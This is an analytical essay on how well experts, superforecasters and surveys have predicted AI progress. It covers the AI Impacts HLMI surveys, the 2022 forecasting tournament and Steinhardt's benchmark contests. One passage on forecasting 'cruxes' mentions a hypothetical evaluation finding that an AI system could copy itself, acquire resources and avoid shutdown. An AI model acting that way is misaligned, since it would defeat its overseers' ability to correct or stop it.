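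The philosophers broadened the panel a little, but their median differed from that of the most cited authors by only two years. The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI. The general intelligence group gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems, came fourth with 39.6% of replies, after cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, except that 46% of the general intelligence group and none of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). HLMI hasn't arrived, so the low ranking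 of neural networks may still prove right. If it was a mistake, mixing the four groups couldn't have corrected it, because all of them made it.

Earlier polls differed more sharply. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, attendees cast 123 votes on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% were for never and another 41% were for more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave AI a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions differed, and so did the kinds of people who chose to attend each conference.

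### Experts and everyone else

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared experts' published predictions of when AI would arrive with those of non-experts. The two sets looked alike, and the most common prediction in both was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Müller and Bostrom similarly remark that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks.

Journalists have turned this similarity into a claim about accuracy. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5 probability of human extinction*, for example, reports that 2012 research found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's. The data don't support that claim, because every prediction of human-level AI whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong, no matter who made it, and the rest couldn't be checked yet.

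Published predictions are also a poor sample of opinion, because someone who expects AI within 20 years has more reason to publish a date than someone who expects it in 200 years or never. This bias affects experts and non-experts alike, so it could make the two groups look more similar than they are. Experts also disagree with one another, as shown by the ten-year gap between the general intelligence group and the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison gives a reason to doubt that expertise in AI helps people predict when it will arrive, but it doesn't show that experts and non-experts forecast equally well.

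### A larger sample and an earlier date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences, and it uses the stricter definition of HLMI. The respondent counts below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers to that survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

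| Survey | Publication venues | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in the latest survey. The wait shortened by 27 years over an eight-year period, so the researchers have not simply kept HLMI a fixed number of years away.

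The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the sample almost quadrupled. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that including the new venues had no notable effect on opinion. The shift came because researchers of the same kind had changed their minds during a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Increasing the sample from 738 respondents to 2,778 roughly halves the sampling error, which is the uncertainty about what AI researchers as a group believe, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their 2023 curve is narrower because the sample was larger, not because opinions converged.

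The size of the revision also implies a minimum error, even though HLMI has not arrived. The 2022 and 2023 dates are 13 years apart, so at least one of them will be wrong by six and a half years or more, whenever HLMI arrives. The 2022 and 2024 dates are 18 years apart, so at least one of those will be wrong by nine years or more.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something, but this revision was oddly uneven. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, and the average date for those moved only 1.0 year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027. So the respondents brought the distant event much closer while changing their views of the steps towards it only slightly. They may have concluded that progress would speed up later on, or the excitement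 of 2023 may have influenced their answers to vague questions more than to precise ones.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts has also asked when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls "full automation of labor." As with HLMI, it tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

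Respondents put full automation much later than HLMI. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. The date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and is 2098 in the latest, still 56 years after HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect people to have machines that do everything better and then leave them idle for generations.

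Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question on full automation after estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and naming an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", and others may have estimated when the technology would be adopted, despite the instruction not to.

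None of these explanations involves a difference in expertise, because AI Impacts drew the respondents to each question from the same pool of researchers. Changing the wording shifted the date by 69 years, while Müller and Bostrom's four groups, who all answered the same question, differed by ten years. Comparing professions therefore requires identical questions. An organiser who asked AI researchers about tasks and economists about occupations could find a gap of decades and wrongly attribute it to their training.

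One remedy is to ask about something measurable. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel from several professions when an AI model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's answer is 2030.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Forecasts of the same event depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half its respondents in how many years the event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (the "fixed-probabilities" version). It asks the other half for the probability that the event will have happened within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the "fixed-years" version).

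In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and the fixed-years answers implied a 50% chance by 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

The question format affects comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, and their overall median was 2040, the same year that the 2023 respondents gave under that version. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two surveys used different definitions and combined the answers differently. But comparing 2040 with 2047 would wrongly suggest that experts had become more cautious, because of the difference in format. The format does not explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, since both surveys used both versions.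 Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

Many of the answers also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in the 2016 survey for full automation of labor were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Such round numbers give little sign that the typical respondent had a detailed model of how automation would proceed.

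### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies only three points. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, which gives a smooth curve for that person's probability that the event will have happened by each future year. It then averages the probabilities across respondents for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never happen. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box. When asked by what year HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, 16.5% ticked it, and 4.1% ticked it for a 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the reported dates are somewhat earlier than respondents expected.

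More importantly, averaging the curves hides how much researchers disagree. In 2023 the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. To take an invented example, ten researchers would produce that average if they all said 10%, or if one was certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine thought it impossible by then. The median would be 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and released code that lets others test different methods. He rated several changes to the analysis by how much they would matter and how confident he was that they were improvements.

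| Change to the analysis | Effect | Adamczewski's confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of individual responses | High, on how readers understand the results | Very high |
| Combine the answers on HLMI and full automation | High, on how readers understand the results | Moderate |
| Take medians instead of means | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Fit more flexible curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

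The choice of curve has very little effect on the published year, although it looks like the most arbitrary step. Using the median instead of the mean changes the year a great deal, and Adamczewski has almost no confidence that the median would be better. The published year therefore depends on a choice that the survey data can't settle.

Combining the two questions treats the gap between their answers as a framing effect, which can be averaged out like the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers. The combined 2023 curve must then reach 50% somewhere between 2047 and 2116. Combining them is reasonable if respondents had the same event in mind for both questions. If some were instead estimating when AI would be adopted across the economy, the combined date would describe neither event.

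Adamczewski is most confident about showing the range of answers, which the researchers themselves may need to see. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Only 10% said "a lot", though individual forecasts varied very widely.

### Differences among AI researchers

AI researchers' forecasts differ by region. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2023, people who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else did. The gap may have narrowed, but the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined rather than with North America alone. In either year, a sample with a different regional mix would have produced a different date.

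Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than those at the leading AI companies. An interview study of this size can't measure the gap, but it suggests that the AI Impacts surveys may lean towards scepticism. AI Impacts finds participants through their publications at certain venues, where the leading companies have been publishing less. Portfolio reports that the survey team itself thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented.

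Other distortions may work in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys can over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Sending more invitations to the same list can't show whether the 90% who didn't reply think differently.

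A much smaller poll gives far earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as a system that matches a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The median answer was therefore between three and five years, or about 2029 to 2031. AI has advanced a great deal since December 2024, but the poll's definition was also easier to meet than HLMI, since it didn't require physical work or outperforming people on cost. It is not known how much each contributes to the difference from 2042.

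### Milestones that have come due

The AI Impacts surveys ask about dozens of specific tasks, so someone could in principle grade the researchers' forecasts, but any record of hits and misses is still patchy. AI Impacts keeps asking about every task, whether or not it thinks an AI system has already done it, and has not published the dates on which each became feasible. Most of the 2023 forecasts also fall in the years up to 2033.

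Some older forecasts put human-level AI too early. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, in which 17% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence in 20 years. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 5% of votes were for machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence within ten years. Most respondents in both polls avoided this error.

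On narrower tasks, by contrast, the clearest errors were forecasts that set dates too late. The 21 enthusiasts at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030. Language models could do that years before then, so even a group selected for its optimism underestimated progress on this kind of test.

The forecast for mathematics may have been further off. In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals. The company Physical Superintelligence claims that its system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in the theory of quantum computing, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The company says that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted the result. Lean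 doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, so mathematicians still have to confirm that. If they do, and a top journal would accept the proof, AI reached the milestone almost two decades earlier than forecast.

Progress on writing had already surprised the respondents by 2023. AI Impacts reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents cut their expected wait for an AI-written bestseller by more than half and now expected one by about 2030. They also moved their forecast for the automation of their own job, AI research, about 25 years earlier.

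AI researchers may share a tendency to overrate the difficulty of work like their own. Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. Respondents to the same survey expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, five years before it could produce publishable theorems, an order that electricians might have reversed.

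## Domain experts and superforecasters together: the 2022 tournament

The AI Impacts surveys draw on a single profession, and few of their forecasts can be checked yet. In 2022, Tetlock's research team gave AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of those questions resolved within three years, so we can measure how accurate each group was on AI and how accurate a mixture of the two would have been.

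Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while the other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. On questions about AI risk, the institute counts only the AI specialists as "domain experts", so the superforecasters, who are generalists, outnumbered them almost three to one.

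### Stages and rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger from engineered diseases, the organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The merged teams debated the questions again, and their members submitted new individual forecasts. This order let each group form its own view before hearing the other's, which preserves some of the independence that makes a second group worth adding.

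The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions that would resolve later, they used reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. The organisers also offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

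Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's habits, since they are a small community that has discussed forecasts for years. Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect a shared bias. If everyone on a panel expects an event ten years too late, whoever comes closest to predicting that wrong date gets the highest score.

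### The first 38 questions

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute published scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Accounts of the tournament usually mention 59 questions, presumably counting a question about several dates as one.

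Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the median to the 57th percentile. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

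The individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, though, one predicting no change and the other continuing the recent trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Pooling forecasts affected accuracy much more than whether a forecaster was a domain expert or a superforecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

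The median forecast of the 89 superforecasters alone would also have improved on the typical superforecaster, so mixing professions does not account for all of that gain. Whether the experts added anything depends on how their errors differed from the superforecasters'.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. On both questions, averaging the two medians would have given a worse forecast than the superforecasters' alone.

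Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. So the experts forecast faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less accurate on climate and more accurate on AI. The experts in the two fields were different people, and one possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast change in their own field. If so, the AI experts were more accurate partly because their field then moved very quickly.

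### A pool for four AI milestones

Four of the AI outcomes greatly surprised the participants. Three were scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition problems in mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual result. The last column of the table weights both groups equally.

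| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Mean log score (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.60 | 1.94 |

The experts' mean log score is (1.54 + 1.39 + 0.83 + 2.45)/4 = 1.55. Choosing one of the two groups by coin toss would give an expected score of 2.07, halfway between the groups' scores of 1.55 and 2.60. The pool's score of 1.94 is slightly better than that, but clearly worse than the experts' score.

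Averaging two different probabilities guarantees the pool's advantage over the coin toss under both the log score and the Brier score, so we can't learn anything about these forecasters from it. Comparing the pool with the experts is more informative. On any single question the pooled probability lies between the two groups' probabilities, so the pool can beat both groups overall only if each group does better than the other on some of the questions. The experts did better on all four, so the pool could not beat them.

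If the superforecasters and experts had swapped answers on QuALITY and the Olympiad, the eight probabilities would be the same and the pool would still score 1.94. But the two groups would score about 2.08 and 2.07, so the pool would beat both. Pooling the actual forecasts did not beat both groups, because both underestimated AI and one consistently underestimated it more.

The dates for the Olympiad show the same pattern. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts expected AI to win its first gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, the experts' by about five years, so averaging them gave a worse forecast than the experts' alone. The average, mid-2032, was about seven years too late.

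Giving each group equal weight also favoured the experts. With equal weight for each person, the 89 superforecasters would have outweighed the 32 AI specialists, and the pool would have scored about 2.19, worse than the coin toss. When newcomers greatly outnumber the original panel, weighting people equally can make the pooled forecast almost the same as the newcomers' own.

However, four questions are very little evidence, and these four are closely related. Two concerned mathematics, and all four depended on how fast AI systems, especially language models, would improve between 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have done badly on all of them.

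The four results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of roughly 4 to 65, depending on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 0.2% for all four together (21.4% × 25% × 43.5% × 8.6%) and the superforecasters' about 0.003%, which gives the factor of about 65. If they were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the factor is just under 4. The true factor is probably nearer the lower figure. Had progress stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate on every question.

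The experts' advantage may also have come more from wider ranges than from a better central guess. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, quotes the original report as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for 2030 on the same three benchmarks. Two groups can have nearly the same median while one gives extreme outcomes two or three times the probability, and the scores AI systems reached were extreme by both groups' standards.

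### Does a record in geopolitics carry over to AI?

Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. Anyone who favours their AI forecasts over the specialists' has to argue that this skill also applies to much longer-run questions about a technical subject.

Part of the argument is about base rates, since many confident predictions about AI have failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He could easily see why someone who followed AI through news headlines would see 75 years of exaggeration, with the goal always about 30 years away. Sceptics in the tournament also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted.

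The superforecasters could also read public surveys of AI researchers and, in the merged teams, question experts directly. This gave them the chance to learn much of what the experts knew and discount whatever seemed like enthusiasm. Besides knowledge of AI, forecasting an AI catastrophe requires judgement about how governments, armies and companies would respond, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority on those subjects.

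The experts who took part may not have been representative of their profession. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious danger. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one commenter argues that people already worried about AI are more likely to volunteer for such exercises, so the typical AI expert probably expects less danger than the tournament's figures imply. That is a good reason not to treat the experts' median as the opinion of the profession, but it doesn't show that the experts who took part were poor forecasters. On the four milestones, their higher expectations of AI made their forecasts more accurate.

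Superforecasters' record may not carry over to long-range questions about AI, because it comes from questions that resolve much sooner. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. A question about 2100 runs more than a hundred times as long. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting by AI systems, states that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others, but it is summarizing earlier research and does not test the claim.

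Base rates are also less helpful when forecasters disagree about which past cases are similar. A forecaster who looked at past promises about AI would have expected slow progress, while one who looked at recent benchmark scores would have expected fast progress. Deciding which history is relevant may require technical knowledge. McCluskey describes a colleague who doubted that an AI system could ever understand causality and began to reconsider only after McCluskey pointed him to existing research on the problem. In the follow-up study, one sceptic forecasting the price of computing power admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise".

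Good forecasters do not all share the tournament superforecasters' low estimates. In the summer of 2022, the pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus was a 30% chance of a global catastrophe this century, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks. Both the low and the high estimates may therefore partly reflect who took part.

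McCluskey's account also complicates the argument for specialists. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, but he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say the sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. If his impression holds for the typical AI expert in the tournament, the experts' advantage on the milestones came more from following the field closely than from building AI systems.

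The evidence tends to favour experts over superforecasters on near-term questions about what AI systems can do. Despite their track record, superforecasters were not measurably more accurate than experts across all 38 questions, and they did worse on the four AI milestones. They continued to underestimate benchmark progress in the separate contests that Sarma and colleagues describe. For catastrophes, where knowledge of politics should help most, there is no result yet for either group. An organiser could reasonably trust experts more on near-term AI capabilities without trusting them more on catastrophes.

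### Why months of argument changed so little

The merged teams were supposed to persuade each other. They disagreed most about AI, as the median forecasts in Hadshar's account show. Here, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
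| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Announcing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. The disagreement was not mainly about timing, since it persisted when the organisers asked participants after the tournament to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

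Critics blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions and should have focused on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Astral Codex Ten added that many participants had hardly met the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months might not be enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other topics.

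Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

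The format was far more intensive than the tournament's. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. They did this well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement.

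Yet the forecasts hardly converged. At the start, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to the release of GPT-4 that spring.

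The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. From about 250 suggestions, the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions and asked each person how likely each event was and what they would believe about catastrophe if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap in expectation by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

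Probability theory explains part of this. A forecaster's current probability of catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold if some event happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and gives an event a 20% chance can therefore rise to at most 0.1%/0.2 = 0.5% if it occurs. An event could raise that estimate to 10% only if the sceptic now thinks it at most 1% likely. Any event that would convert a firm sceptic must seem very unlikely to them beforehand, so in expectation it closes little of the gap.

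The two sides also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' tended to involve lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Faster progress in AI abilities was a weak crux for both groups, so the milestones on which the experts beat the superforecasters would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

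The sceptics and the concerned agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. They disagreed more about timing. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic gave 2450.

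Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to general worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Evidence about AI in the next few years doesn't settle which starting point is right. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, so social ties may also have kept the groups from agreeing. However, people can reasonably treat a change of view among trusted colleagues as a sign of new evidence.

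The study was small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so it can't show how a typical expert and a typical superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of discussion. But beliefs often shift little in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects among scholars, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

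Agreement alone would not have improved on a pooled forecast. If the two groups had met halfway on each of the four AI milestones, each would have scored 1.94, the same as the pool. Debate would have improved on that score only if it had moved the superforecasters more than halfway towards the experts, and the participants could not tell from the 2022 discussions which group should move.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

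The participants who forecast 2024 and 2025 well did not share a view of 2100. The institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of AI risk and other long-run dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organiser therefore could not have used the early scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

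This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero even with all 169 participants. The scores also combined questions on AI with questions on climate, weapons and disease, so someone who foresaw the rise of language models but misjudged the price of hydrogen could have ended up with an average score.

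In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' answers, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar considers it plausible that these people are better forecasters in general, but the method is new, and five experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

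More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Both groups thought it much more likely that he won't have, but that result would be weak evidence about which group to believe, because it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

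## Benchmark contests and open forecasting platforms, 2021 to 2026

A year before the tournament, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began a quicker test of generalist forecasters. In August 2021 his research group paid them to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

### Steinhardt's paid forecasters

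The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $20 per forecast.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
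| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Three of the forecasts were too low and one was too high. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss two or more of the results only about 5% of the time. Two of the benchmarks depended on the same language models, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

The largest miss depended on when Google published the MATH result for its language model Minerva. The result came out on the day the question closed and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. But the forecasters would still have underestimated the pace of progress, since they didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025.

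Low pay and poor tools don't fully explain the error. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, and $20 is a weak incentive. Steinhardt therefore also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

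Steinhardt himself had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high in 2021. He suspected from informal conversations that most machine-learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did, but neither he nor they had registered numerical forecasts.

### What a specialist added in the second round

In July 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group, Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He could compare them with new forecasts on Hypermind and those on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. The table adds an equal-weight pool of Steinhardt's and Hypermind's forecasts.

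| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Pool of Hypermind and Steinhardt | 68.6% | 77.3% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

On MATH, Hypermind's forecast was too low and Steinhardt's was too high, so their average missed by only one point. On MMLU, both forecasts were too low, and the average missed by nine points, while Steinhardt alone missed by about four. Across the two benchmarks, Steinhardt's own forecasts were more accurate than the averages that included Hypermind's generalists.

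The ranges show a similar contrast. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, and he judges Metaculus slightly more accurate than himself. The MATH result was within Hypermind's range for that benchmark, but the MMLU result was far outside its range, as it had been the year before.

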